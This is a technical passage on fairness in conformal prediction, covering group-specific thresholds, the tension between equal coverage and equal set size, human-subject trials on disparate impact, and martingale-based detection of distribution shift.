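Whether a group needs its own threshold depends on how badly a shared one serves it. Let π be the worst-covered group's share of the population. Let F_worst(q) be that group's coverage at threshold q, and F_rest(q) the coverage of everyone else. A shared threshold makes their weighted average equal to the target, ignoring the small-sample correction:

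π · F_worst(q) + (1 − π) · F_rest(q) = 1 − α.

Subtracting F_worst(q) from both sides gives the worst group's shortfall:

(1 − α) − F_worst(q) = (1 − π)[F_rest(q) − F_worst(q)].

In the hospital, complicated cases made up 0.2 of the total, and their shortfall was 0.8 × (95% − 70%) = 20 percentage points. For the same difference in coverage, a smaller group has a larger shortfall, because its errors affect the average that determines the threshold less. A developer can estimate an upper bound on the shortfall from labelled data before choosing a threshold, by replacing the difference in brackets with the largest gap between the two coverage rates at any threshold.

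*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) measured the shortfall on two image benchmarks in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background. In CelebA, it has to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and hair colour is correlated with annotated sex. The groups are the four combinations of label and background in Waterbirds, and of label and annotated sex in CelebA. Only 2.5% of the Waterbirds calibration pictures showed waterbirds on land.

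The researchers extracted image features with four pretrained networks and trained a final layer on them in five ways. One was ordinary training, and the other four were meant to raise accuracy in the group where it was lowest, for example by using equal numbers of pictures from each group. The researchers then calibrated every model with APS scores and a 90% coverage target, first with one shared threshold and then with one per group.

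With the CLIP network and ordinary training, the shared threshold covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Per-group thresholds raised the worst group's coverage by 34.5 percentage points, to 85%, without changing the model. The table shows the worst group's coverage in all eight settings. Its last two columns give the difference between the training methods with the highest and lowest worst-group coverage, after the researchers excluded models with very low worst-group accuracy.

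| Benchmark and network | Ordinary training, shared threshold | Ordinary training, per-group thresholds | Range across training methods, shared | Range across training methods, per-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 29.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 35.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Waterbirds, DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |
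| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 21.7 points | 0.7 points |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 88.0% | 7.1 points | 0.3 points |
| CelebA, CLIP | 82.2% | 88.6% | 5.9 points | 0.3 points |
| CelebA, DINOv2 | 81.3% | 88.5% | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 80.4% | 88.6% | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |

The per-group figures are below 90% because each is the lowest of four noisy coverage rates. The average over the four groups was 90.2%. When Octadion and colleagues simulated a perfectly valid procedure with the same group sizes, its worst group had 87.0% coverage on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA. The observed worst-group averages were 86.6% and 88.0%.

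Training had a large effect on worst-group coverage under a shared threshold and almost none under per-group thresholds. The same held when the researchers retrained the whole ResNet-50 network on Waterbirds. A training objective aimed at the worst group raised that group's accuracy from 52% to 74% and its coverage under a shared threshold from 57% to 73%. With per-group thresholds, the group's coverage was about 86% for both the ordinary and the improved network.

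Better training can still help. With CLIP on Waterbirds, retraining the final layer on balanced data gave 85.0% worst-group coverage under a shared threshold, almost the same as the ordinary model reached with per-group thresholds. Under per-group thresholds, the best of the alternative training methods also gave the worst group smaller prediction sets than ordinary training in five of the six settings that allowed a comparison, although picking the best of several methods makes that result more likely.

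Per-group thresholds can raise coverage by making prediction sets larger. For the ordinary CLIP model on Waterbirds, the average set grew from 0.98 labels to 1.21, and the worst group's from 1.08 to 1.28. Waterbirds has only two labels, so a set with both is uninformative, and at least 28% of the worst group's sets must have contained both. On CelebA, however, the average set shrank in all four settings. The worst-covered group there was usually a large one, with 47.5% of the calibration data, so its coverage fell short because its scores were higher, not because it was rare.

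Using these thresholds on a new picture requires knowing the background but not the species. To test the label "waterbird" on a picture taken on land, the program uses the threshold for waterbirds on land. Octadion and colleagues also tried predicting the background, or the annotated sex in CelebA, from the image features. In 30 of 34 combinations of setting and training method, worst-group coverage was within two percentage points of the result with true groups, and the largest difference was 5.1 points. With the simple softmax score instead of APS, nine combinations differed by more than two points. The accuracy of the group predictor poorly predicted which combinations would fail. Errors are most harmful when a member of a hard group is assigned to an easy one, because the program then applies too low a threshold.

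When the attribute is sex or ethnicity, predicting it means inferring sensitive information that a person may not have disclosed, and sometimes getting it wrong. The researchers therefore recommend this version only when the operator already lawfully holds the attribute, or for internal audits that don't affect decisions about individuals.

The evidence comes from two benchmarks with two labels each, and the researchers retrained only one network in full. Their ResNet-50 models were also less accurate than published ones. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51%, compared with a published 73%, so a better model might have had a smaller coverage shortfall to correct. The theorem already implies that per-group thresholds bring coverage close to the target. The experiment adds a measurement of the shortfall under a shared threshold, which ranged from 8 to 39 percentage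 points with ordinary training. Developers should measure this shortfall for their own model before deciding that one threshold is enough.

### Overlapping groups

The four groups in Waterbirds don't overlap, but a patient can be a woman, over 65 and diabetic at the same time. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that even when coverage is equal for women and men overall, large differences can remain within smaller groups, such as occupations. Coverage could be 90% for each sex overall but 95% for women and 75% for men among nurses. Their method, Tilted Mondrian, raises the scores of the better-covered sex within each occupation, lowers those of the other, and calibrates so that the guarantee still holds for women overall and for men overall. It reduces the differences within occupations but doesn't guarantee a coverage level for each one.

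To guarantee coverage for several overlapping groups, a developer could calibrate each group separately and give each person the highest threshold among their groups. This is safe but makes many sets larger than necessary. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, instead fit one adjustment per group and add up the adjustments that apply to a person:

threshold(x) = f₀(x) + sum of λ_g over all groups g that contain x,

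where f₀ is any starting threshold. Their algorithm, BatchGCP, chooses the adjustments λ_g to minimize the pinball loss, the same unequal penalty that quantile regression uses.

For a 90% target, a small increase in the adjustment for women raises the loss by 0.1 per unit for every woman whose set already contains the true label, and lowers it by 0.9 for every woman whose set misses it. These effects balance when 90% of women have sets that contain the true label. At the minimum, no change in any adjustment reduces the loss, so this balance holds for every group on the list at once. If scores are continuous, the balance is exact for the data distribution. In practice the algorithm works from a sample, and the guarantee is that coverage is probably close to the target.

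This can greatly reduce the calibration data needed. In one experiment, Jung and colleagues used ten yes/no attributes, which define 20 overlapping groups but 1,024 separate combinations. Their 15,000 calibration examples provided about 7,500 per group but only about 15 per combination. BatchGCP's coverage was very close to the 90% target in all 20 groups, while taking the highest threshold gave coverage above the target in nearly all of them. The results were similar when they predicted incomes from US census data for groups defined by race and sex. However, if the listed groups include women and people over 65, BatchGCP does not guarantee coverage for women over 65 unless they are also listed as a separate group.

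A method can have the right coverage in every group and still give uninformative predictions. For example, it could give 90% of women all possible labels and the other 10% none. *Multivalid* coverage rules this out by requiring coverage to meet the target within each group at each value of the threshold. A second algorithm, BatchMVP, repeatedly finds a combination of group and threshold value with the wrong coverage and corrects it. In the census experiment it needed about 11 corrections on average.

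The guarantee is approximate, and it is weaker for rare combinations because the permitted error grows as a combination's share of the population shrinks. Jung and colleagues' worst-case sample size has a leading constant of 92,928 and grows roughly with the sixth power of the precision required, so it is not a practical guide to how much data to collect. They suggest a less pessimistic bound based on the number of corrections actually made.

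Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed a related regression method with a guarantee for small samples. Lee and Ren describe its coverage, averaged over calibration sets, as at least 1 − α in every group on a finite list, even when groups overlap. The method needs extra computation because its regression includes the new case, whose score is unknown. In 2025, Konstantina Bairaktari and colleagues extended group guarantees to fractional membership, which is useful when a record gives only a probability that someone belongs to a group.

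### Finding groups from the data

A developer may not know in advance which groups the model serves badly. If the developer searches the calibration data for the worst-covered group and then recalibrates on the same data, this breaks exchangeability, because the search uses the calibration cases but not the new case. Choosing a score on those data would break it for the same reason.

Zhou and Sesia restore the symmetry with a method called adaptively fair conformal prediction. For each new case, the program tries every possible label, adding the case to the calibration data with that label. It then builds a prediction set for each example from all the others and records how often the sets miss in each group. If the worst group's error rate is significantly above α, the program selects the attribute that defines that group, such as age. For each label that led to a selection, it also builds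 a set calibrated on people who share the new person's value of the selected attribute. The final prediction set combines these sets with the ordinary one. The final selection includes an attribute only if the program picks it for every label.

The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α given the person's value of the attribute it finally selects. If it selects none, it guarantees only overall coverage. The method offers a weaker guarantee than equalized coverage for all combinations of attributes, but it needs less data. In a simulated diagnosis task, one group made up 10% of patients and was harder to diagnose. The method reached about the target coverage for this group with sets not much larger than ordinary ones, while separate thresholds for all combinations of three attributes made the sets very large. At the smallest sample size, only about ten of the 100 calibration examples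 came from this group, and the method often selected no attribute.

Checking coverage one attribute at a time can miss groups with poor coverage. If a model works badly for white women and black men but well for black women and white men, coverage may look equal by race and by sex. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, train a neural network to find such groups. The network searches for the subset of the calibration data, above a minimum size, that has the lowest coverage. The final prediction set combines the ordinary set with sets calibrated on samples of the learned groups.

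In a simulation with a hard group of this crossed type, Xu and colleagues' method was the only one to reach 90% coverage in the group at every sample size. A version of Zhou and Sesia's method that selects two attributes reached it with 500 or more examples, but its prediction sets were considerably larger. Xu and colleagues state a coverage guarantee for the learned groups and bound the error in estimating a learned group's coverage. The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of calibration examples in the group. A group that makes up half as much of the data therefore needs a calibration set twice as large for roughly the same precision, and a more flexible network needs an even larger one. Because the network learns from the calibration labels, the simple rank argument doesn't apply, so it is sensible to measure the group's coverage on fresh data.

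### Other fairness criteria

Equalized coverage compares groups as a whole, even if their outcomes differ. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) examines income predictions that satisfied equalized coverage for women and men. Low-income women were covered less often than low-income men, and coverage also differed between high-income women and men. The paper therefore proposes *equal opportunity of coverage*, which requires people with the same true outcome to have the same chance of a correct set in every group. Coverage may differ between outcomes as long as it is at least 1 − α overall.

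This often conflicts with equalized coverage. Suppose that intervals contain the true income for 95% of low earners and 85% of high earners, regardless of sex. If 70% of women and 30% of men are low earners, coverage is 92% for women and 88% for men. Wang and colleagues present a theorem that the two criteria are incompatible whenever outcomes depend on the group and coverage depends on the outcome. This is true with two possible outcomes, but there are exceptions with three or more. If coverage is 80% for low, 90% for middle and 100% for high earners, and all women are middle earners while men are split equally between low and high, coverage is 90% for both sexes and both criteria hold. Such a balance is unlikely in real data, so a developer will usually have to choose between the criteria.

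Wang and colleagues approximate equal opportunity of coverage by dividing the range of outcomes into bins and calibrating separately for each combination of group and bin. Ten bins and two groups would split the calibration data into 20 parts. A new person's true bin is unknown, so the method finds the acceptable values in each bin and combines them, which can leave gaps in the interval. The method also requires the person's group as an input.

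Aditya Vadlamani and colleagues proposed a more general framework in 2025 that adapts several standard fairness criteria to prediction sets. One is demographic parity, which for ordinary predictions means that every group receives a given decision equally often. For prediction sets, it constrains how often a given label, such as "will repay the loan", appears in each group's sets. According to *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026), the framework doesn't need group membership at test time. A lender who isn't allowed to ask applicants about their ethnicity could still use it.

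Guldogan and colleagues propose a criterion for individuals. A prediction set is *counterfactually fair* if the same person would have received the same set had their protected attribute been different, along with any characteristics that would have changed as a result. To predict a student's test score, for example, the method uses a causal model to estimate what the student's record would have been with each value of the attribute. It scores each candidate answer against every version of the record, combines the scores by taking their mean, maximum or minimum, and calibrates the combined score as usual. The order of the versions doesn't affect the result, so the set is the same whichever version is real.

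The method doesn't require dividing the calibration set and keeps the overall coverage guarantee, but it doesn't guarantee equal coverage between groups. It needs each new person's protected attribute. Its fairness proof also requires a correct causal model in which the attribute and the observed record together determine all the unobserved background factors, which must be independent of the attribute. Researchers can use calibration data to check coverage, but not to find out what a student's record would have been in another group.

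## Checking whether equal coverage leads to fair decisions

The fairness criteria considered so far, including Wang and colleagues' equal opportunity of coverage, describe prediction sets, but patients and job applicants have more at stake in the decisions people make with those sets. A doctor who sees four possible diagnoses, for example, still has to choose one treatment. Trials with human participants suggest that equal coverage can make such decisions less fair, although the evidence is weaker than it appears from the main figures.

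### The case for equal coverage

Older fairness criteria constrain the decision itself, for example by requiring a lender to turn down creditworthy applicants equally often in every group. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) point out in *With Malice Towards None* that several of these criteria provably cannot be satisfied at the same time, and that enforcing one can harm the people it was meant to protect. They argue that statisticians should instead report how much they can learn from the data about each person and leave the policy choice to decision-makers. Prediction intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time in every group meet this requirement, and they are visibly wide for any group the model predicts poorly.

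One experiment used data from a 2016 US survey to predict how much medical care each of 15,656 people used. With ordinary conformal intervals and one shared threshold, coverage was 92.0% for non-white people and 87.1% for white people, and every interval was 2.91 units wide on a logarithmic scale. Per-group thresholds brought coverage to about 90% for both groups, with an average width of 2.74 for non-white people and 3.15 for white people. Conformalized quantile regression, which adapts the width to each person, removed most of the coverage gap even with a shared threshold, covering 90.5% of non-white people and 89.4% of white people.

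Some object that wider intervals for one group are themselves unfair, but Romano and colleagues reply that hiding a difference in information would be worse. A wide interval should prompt someone to ask whether the group has too little data, or whether the features were chosen with other people in mind. They consider treatment truly fair when groups have both equal coverage and equal interval widths, and they see unequal widths as a reason to collect more data.

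Their method requires each person's group membership, and they defend using it with an example from criminal justice. Women are less likely than men with similar records to commit a future violent crime, so a risk score that ignores sex can overstate the risk for women.

The argument works best when decision-makers treat a wide interval as a warning and have time to act on it. It is less useful to someone who must give a single answer immediately.

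### Trials with people

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, studied that situation in preregistered randomized trials with 600 online participants. Each participant did one of three tasks:

- choosing among 20 occupations for a person in a photograph shown for one second
- choosing among ten occupations for the subject of a short biography
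- choosing among eight emotions in a recording of an actor's voice.

The protected groups were made up of people in the data, not the participants. They were four age categories for photographs (younger, middle, older and unknown), and women and men for biographies and voices.

Each task had four treatments with 50 participants apiece. Control participants had no help. Participants in the other three treatments saw prediction sets from the same model, with a 90% coverage target. One treatment used a shared threshold, another used per-group thresholds, and the third used average-k prediction, a non-conformal method that chooses a cut-off on the softmax probabilities to produce a given average set size. After 20 practice cases, each participant answered 50 more, for a total of 30,000 answers. Participants could choose a label outside the set and saw the correct answer after every case.

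Cresswell and colleagues tested whether the sets helped every group equally. For each group they estimated an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with the sets divided by the odds without them. Their regression accounted for the difficulty of each case and for answers from the same participant being related. They measured disparity by dividing the highest group's odds ratio by the lowest, so 1 means equal benefit. With per-group thresholds on the voice task, for instance, the odds ratio was 1.43 for female voices and 1.12 for male voices, a disparity of 1.28.

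| Task | Method | Largest coverage gap between groups | Largest gap in average set size | Largest ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| Photographs | Shared threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Per-group thresholds | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
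| Biographies | Shared threshold | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Per-group thresholds | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Voices | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |
| Voices | Shared threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Voices | Per-group thresholds | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

Moving from a shared threshold to per-group thresholds narrowed the coverage gap and increased the disparity on every task. On the photographs, the odds ratio for older people fell from 1.08 to 0.91, so participants did worse with the sets than without them. For younger people it rose slightly, from 1.34 to 1.37. On the biographies, both methods helped both sexes, but the larger benefit shifted from men to women. The odds ratio rose from 1.46 to 1.91 for women and fell from 1.63 to 1.44 for men.

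The individual estimates are noisy. On the photographs, only two of the eight odds ratios for the conformal methods differed from 1 at the 5% significance level, and neither was for older people or people of unknown age. Older people appeared in only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs, or about 160 answers per treatment, so the apparent harm to them may be due to chance.

Those tests also compare having prediction sets with having none. Cresswell and colleagues compare the disparities under the two kinds of threshold directly, but they rely on agreement between three independent datasets instead of a significance test. That agreement is some evidence, but if the kind of threshold made no difference, the disparity would still rise on all three tasks one time in eight. The disparity can also never be below 1, and noise pushes it upward, especially with four groups.

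### How equal coverage can widen the gap

The proposed explanation is that people benefit more from small sets than from high coverage. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that participants were most accurate when the model offered a single label. With a shared threshold, the harder group tends to have coverage below the target. Per-group thresholds correct this by enlarging that group's sets and shrinking the easier group's, so the easier group gets the more useful advice.

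*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening with the same photographs and image model. With a shared threshold, sets for older people had 84.6% coverage and averaged 2.91 labels, and 19% held a single label. Per-group thresholds raised their coverage to 89.0%, but the average set grew to 4.31 labels and no single-label sets remained. For younger people, per-group thresholds lowered coverage from 95.3% to 92.0%, shrank the average set from 2.17 labels to 1.62, and raised the share of single-label sets from 50% to 67%.

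In the human trials, the gap in accuracy gains between the most and least improved groups was larger when the groups differed more in set size and in how often they had single-label sets. The gap showed no clear relation to the difference in coverage or to how often participants chose a label from the set.

But set size can't be the whole explanation. Average-k gave women's and men's biographies almost equal set sizes, yet its disparity was 1.34, slightly higher than with per-group thresholds. The researchers also tuned the score separately for each kind of threshold. On the voice task, this produced a penalty on low-ranked labels of 10.49 with the shared threshold and 0.43 with per-group thresholds. A heavy penalty evens out set sizes by itself, so tuning may account for some of the difference.

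### Language models in place of participants

Human trials are expensive, and Cresswell and colleagues compared only two conformal methods. Liu and colleagues repeated the three tasks with language models as the decision-makers, using models that accept images or audio where necessary. They gave the model each case, the full list of labels and the prediction set, and it had to choose one label. It answered each case four to eight times. The 60,000 answers about biographies cost $0.82, while the 30,000 human answers cost about £1,500 in payments. Because of the low cost, they could also test three more calibration methods and a fourth task, in which the model placed people from US census data into one of ten income brackets. The groups for that task were five racial categories.

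To validate the substitute, they checked whether it reproduced the increase in disparity under per-group thresholds. They express disparity as the percentage by which it exceeds 1, so 1.26 becomes 26%.

| Task | People, shared threshold | People, per-group thresholds | Language model, shared threshold | Language model, per-group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9.0% | 38% |
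| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Voices | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

The direction matches on all three tasks, but the sizes differ widely, and on the biographies the direction depends on the analysis. There, the regression from the human trials gave the opposite order for the language model, with a disparity of 27.4% for the shared threshold and 9.9% for per-group thresholds. The order matched only after Liu and colleagues added a variable for how often the model chose a label from the set.

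They added the variable because the language model chose from the set more often than people did, in 98% of answers about men's biographies under the shared threshold, compared with 94% for people. But their aim was to bring the results into line with the human ones, and reliance on a set depends partly on the set itself. Adjusting for reliance may therefore remove part of what the study is meant to measure. With the adjusted regression, a second language model also gave the expected order on biographies, at 50% and 66%.

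On the voice task, the language model recognized only 21% of the emotions without help, and it was never right when it chose an answer outside the set. Liu and colleagues present the method as a cheap first check before human trials, and the evidence supports only that use.

They were particularly interested in label-clustered calibration, the method that gives labels with similar scores a common threshold. It ignores protected groups when setting thresholds. To explain how it could still affect the gap in set size between groups a and b, let r_a(y) be the average set size for people in group a whose true label is y. The gap has two parts:

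size_a − size_b = Σ [P(y | a) − P(y | b)] · r_a(y) + Σ P(y | b) · [r_a(y) − r_b(y)],

where both sums run over all labels. The first sum comes from differences in how common each label is. If more women than men are in an occupation that the model finds hard, women get larger sets on average. The second sum compares people with the same true label, such as female and male surgeons.

Liu and colleagues bound the first sum by the widest range of average set sizes among labels in the same cluster plus the range of average set sizes between clusters. Putting all labels in one cluster is the same as using a shared threshold. The range between clusters is then zero, but the range within the cluster is wide because it contains both easy and hard labels. Giving each label its own cluster removes the range within clusters, but rare labels then have unstable thresholds and sometimes very large sets.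 An intermediate number of clusters can balance the two ranges. Per-group thresholds tend to enlarge the second sum because they apply different cut-offs to people with the same label.

The result is only an upper limit on the gap and doesn't prove that clustering makes it smaller. In repeated random splits of the biographies and voices, the gap was smallest with two clusters. The next table gives the language models' accuracy on all four tasks, followed by the disparity.

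| Task | Accuracy without sets | Shared threshold | Per-group thresholds | Label-clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 74.0% | 76.9%, disparity 9.0% | 77.1%, disparity 37.7% | 78.8%, disparity 13.5% |
| Biographies | 79.0% | 80.7%, disparity 6.9% | 81.0%, disparity 8.1% | 79.7%, disparity 1.6% |
| Voices | 21.1% | 44.3%, disparity 10.5% | 44.6%, disparity 79.2% | 46.2%, disparity 12.1% |
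| Income | 14.7% | 20.4%, disparity 19.4% | 14.9%, disparity 17.5% | 18.7%, disparity 7.2% |

Label clustering had a lower disparity than per-group thresholds on every task. Compared with an ordinary shared threshold, it had a lower disparity on biographies and income and a slightly higher one on photographs and voices. The income task is an exception to the main pattern, because per-group thresholds had a slightly lower disparity there than the shared threshold. But they raised accuracy on that task by only 0.2 percentage points. The benefit was fairly equal because it was so small, so disparity figures should be reported alongside accuracy figures.

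On all four tasks, disparity across the five calibration methods tended to rise with the set-size gap and fall as the coverage gap grew. Methods that reduce one gap usually increase the other, so these correlations can't show which gap affects disparity.

### Why equal coverage and equal set size conflict

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, show that the tension between the two gaps extends beyond these datasets. They start from the balance described earlier, which they call a conservation law: under a shared threshold, the groups' deviations from the target, weighted by group size, cancel out. They also prove a minimum for the spread of these deviations. This minimum is the standard deviation of the thresholds each group would need on its own, multiplied by a factor that reflects how densely scores lie between those thresholds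 and the shared one. More calibration data doesn't lower the minimum, because it is a property of the population and the score.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example considers three ways of setting thresholds, with the following coverage and average number of diagnoses per set:

| Policy | Routine cases (80%) | Complicated cases (20%) | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 95%, 1.5 diagnoses | 70%, 2.5 diagnoses | 90% |
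| Equal coverage | 90%, 1.2 diagnoses | 90%, 4.0 diagnoses | 90% |
| Equal set size | 97.5%, 2.0 diagnoses | 60%, 2.0 diagnoses | 90% |

All three policies meet the ordinary guarantee. Equal coverage increases the difference in set size from 1.0 to 2.8 diagnoses, while equal set size increases the difference in coverage from 25 to 37.5 percentage points.

Equal coverage leads to unequal set sizes if complicated cases need a higher threshold than routine ones to reach 90% coverage and would have larger sets even at the routine threshold. Raising their threshold can only add labels, so their sets are still larger at 90% coverage. Without the second condition, complicated cases could have fewer labels below any given score, and the set sizes might happen to match. Equal coverage and equal set size therefore conflict in general, but not in every possible population.

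The hospital could instead start from equal coverage of 90% and move both groups to a common set size between 1.2 and 4.0. Sets for routine cases would then grow and their coverage would rise above 90%, while sets for complicated cases would shrink and their coverage would fall below it. The theorem also gives a minimum for this fall. If every additional diagnosis adds at least 13 points to the coverage of complicated cases, removing two lowers it by at least 26 points, and in the example it falls by 30.

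The conflict between equal coverage and equal set size can be small when groups are similar. Gao and colleagues found that, with a fairly accurate classifier on biographies, equalizing set size lowered coverage for women by only 0.2 percentage points compared with per-group thresholds. On photographs, people of unknown age had the largest sets under equal coverage, averaging 2.71 labels. Reducing these to the common size of 2.17 lowered the group's coverage by 4.2 points. Gao and colleagues don't say which standard is fairer.

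### When to require each standard

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set size, or the frequency of single-label sets, instead of coverage. This can be worse for the group with harder cases. Under equal set size in the hospital example, 40% of complicated patients get a set that omits their actual diagnosis, so a doctor who considers only the listed diagnoses can be right for at most 60% of them. With equal coverage the limit is 90%, although choosing among four diagnoses is harder than choosing between two. Participants in the trials were free to ignore the sets, and immediate feedback helped them learn when to do so. Many doctors don't get that feedback for weeks, if at all.

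The hospital could avoid this loss by listing four diagnoses on average for each group of patients. Coverage would stay at 90% for complicated cases and rise above 97.5% for routine ones. The theorem allows this because coverage is no longer equal, though every group still has at least 90%. Routine patients would be worse off, because their doctors would lose the short lists that helped them most.

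Liu and colleagues tested a method with a similar effect, backward conformal prediction, which limits the set size and lets the coverage level vary. On photographs, it produced sets of about 3.5 labels for every age group and had the lowest disparity, 8.5%, but it raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for label clustering.

A minimum coverage level for each group is the better requirement when a missed label is the main harm. If a hospital uses the sets to decide which dangerous diseases it can stop testing for, a missing diagnosis may be fatal, while an extra one only leads to another test. Such a minimum also suits audits and regulation, because an auditor can check coverage with labelled cases from each group without knowing who will use the sets or how. In the Waterbirds study, a model that covered only 51% of one group would have passed a check of overall coverage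 and might also have passed a check for equal set sizes.

Equal usefulness is the better goal when the set is advice to someone who must choose a single answer and all mistakes are about equally harmful. Equal set size is only a rough proxy for equal usefulness, as the average-k results on the biographies showed. The direct test is to have the intended users decide cases with and without the sets and compare the accuracy gain across groups. Liu and colleagues suggest using the set-size gap to narrow the candidate methods before such a test. None of the three tasks in the human trials involved professionals making decisions in their own field, so a hospital would need to run the test with its own doctors.

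Changing the thresholds only trades a gap in coverage between groups for a gap in set size. Reducing both gaps requires a better model or score for the group whose outcomes are harder to predict. Romano and colleagues wanted unequal interval lengths to prompt this kind of improvement.

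## Detecting that calibration data no longer match deployment

Every threshold described so far, whether shared or per-group, depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. If a hospital replaces a scanner, its new cases can differ from the calibration cases, yet the prediction sets may look the same. The hospital's ability to notice the change depends largely on whether it later learns the correct diagnoses.

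### Coverage lost between hospitals

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) trained a system to find cancer in prostate biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial (*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*). On 794 further biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, prediction sets with a 99.9% coverage target missed the correct answer once. The sets contained both "cancer" and "benign" for 22% of the biopsies, which would then go to a pathologist.

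The researchers then retrained the system on images from one make of scanner and tested it on 449 slides, each scanned with that make and with another. Error rates were valid with the familiar scanner but exceeded the permitted rate at every level with the other. A statistical test comparing predictions on new and calibration slides needed 49 slides to detect the change of scanner, but only 10 when the laboratory also changed and 12 for slides from a hospital in Norway.

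Coverage loss differs widely between sites. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, one network's prediction sets, calibrated on its original dataset, contained the true label for 92.1% of cases in a second dataset but only 75.4% in a third. Recalibrating with labels for a tenth of the third dataset raised coverage there to 95.4%, but the average set grew from 1.04 labels to 1.91, and the share of single-label sets fell from 95% to 21%. The small sets produced before recalibration therefore did not reflect how poorly the network worked on that dataset.

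In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, prediction sets with a 95% coverage target contained the true label for about 85% of pancreatic cancer patients in a new cohort. Reweighting the calibration data for covariate shift made no difference. One of the four procedures gave every patient exactly one label, so its 85.3% coverage was the classifier's accuracy.

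Recalibrating on local labels restores the guarantee because the new calibration cases are exchangeable with the new patients. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* describes a test on 2,000 images from an outside dataset. After calibration on half of them, prediction sets with a 90% coverage target contained the correct label for 90.2% of the other half.

### Betting against exchangeability

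If correct diagnoses arrive later, the hospital can compute each case's conformal p-value at its true label. Monitoring uses a randomized version:

p = (number of calibration scores above the new score + u · (1 + number tied with it)) / (n + 1),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With the nine image scores, a case scoring 0.60 now gets a random p-value between 0.1 and 0.2 instead of exactly 0.2. Under exchangeability these p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. After a harmful shift the true labels tend to have high scores, and the p-values crowd towards zero.

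One low p-value proves little, and a hospital that repeats an ordinary 5% test every week will sooner or later get a false alarm. A *conformal test martingale* avoids this by treating the monitoring as a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1 it bets on low p-values, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.45 and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is exactly 1 whichever bet the program makes. It may choose each bet using earlier p-values, but not the one it is about to see. Each case joins the calibration set once the program has computed its p-value, which keeps the p-values independent under exchangeability.

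*Ville's inequality* bounds the probability that such a stake grows large by luck. Suppose the program stops betting once the stake reaches 100. The bets are fair under exchangeability, so the expected final stake cannot exceed 1. If the stake reaches 100 with probability q, the expected final stake is at least 100q, so q is at most 1%. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of sounding falsely, however long the monitoring lasts.

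A large shift can trigger the alarm quickly. If every new score falls in the upper half of a large calibration set, betting on low p-values multiplies the stake by about 1.24 per case, so the stake reaches 100 times its starting value after about 21 cases. Milder shifts take much longer to detect.

### Separating harmless shifts from harmful ones

Exchangeability can fail without harming anyone. If a clinic begins to see more young patients, whose risk of sepsis is easier to predict, coverage may rise, yet the martingale will eventually sound an alarm. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, address this by running two martingales. One uses only the inputs and measures how far each new patient lies from earlier ones. When it detects a change, the program starts to estimate how much more common each type of patient has become, and it weights the calibration scores accordingly in the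 second martingale. Together they suggest a diagnosis:

| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays low | The inputs changed, and reweighting copes |
| Rises | Rises | The inputs changed too much for reweighting to cope |
| Stays low | Rises | The relation from input to label changed |

The second row also fits a change in both the inputs and their relation to the labels, so the diagnosis only suggests what to investigate. The limit on false alarms applies if that relation is unchanged and the estimated weights are exactly right, so an alarm may come from poor weights. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem, which originally omitted a condition needed for the p-values to be independent. The condition is that a shift may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. The covariate-shift setting of their experiments satisfies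 this condition.

In a test on medical-expenditure data, a harmless shift began after 500 of 3,000 cases. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though coverage had risen. The weighted martingale did not, and its prediction intervals narrowed while coverage stayed on target. On images with added brightness, it raised no alarm for mild corruption but did at the highest level.

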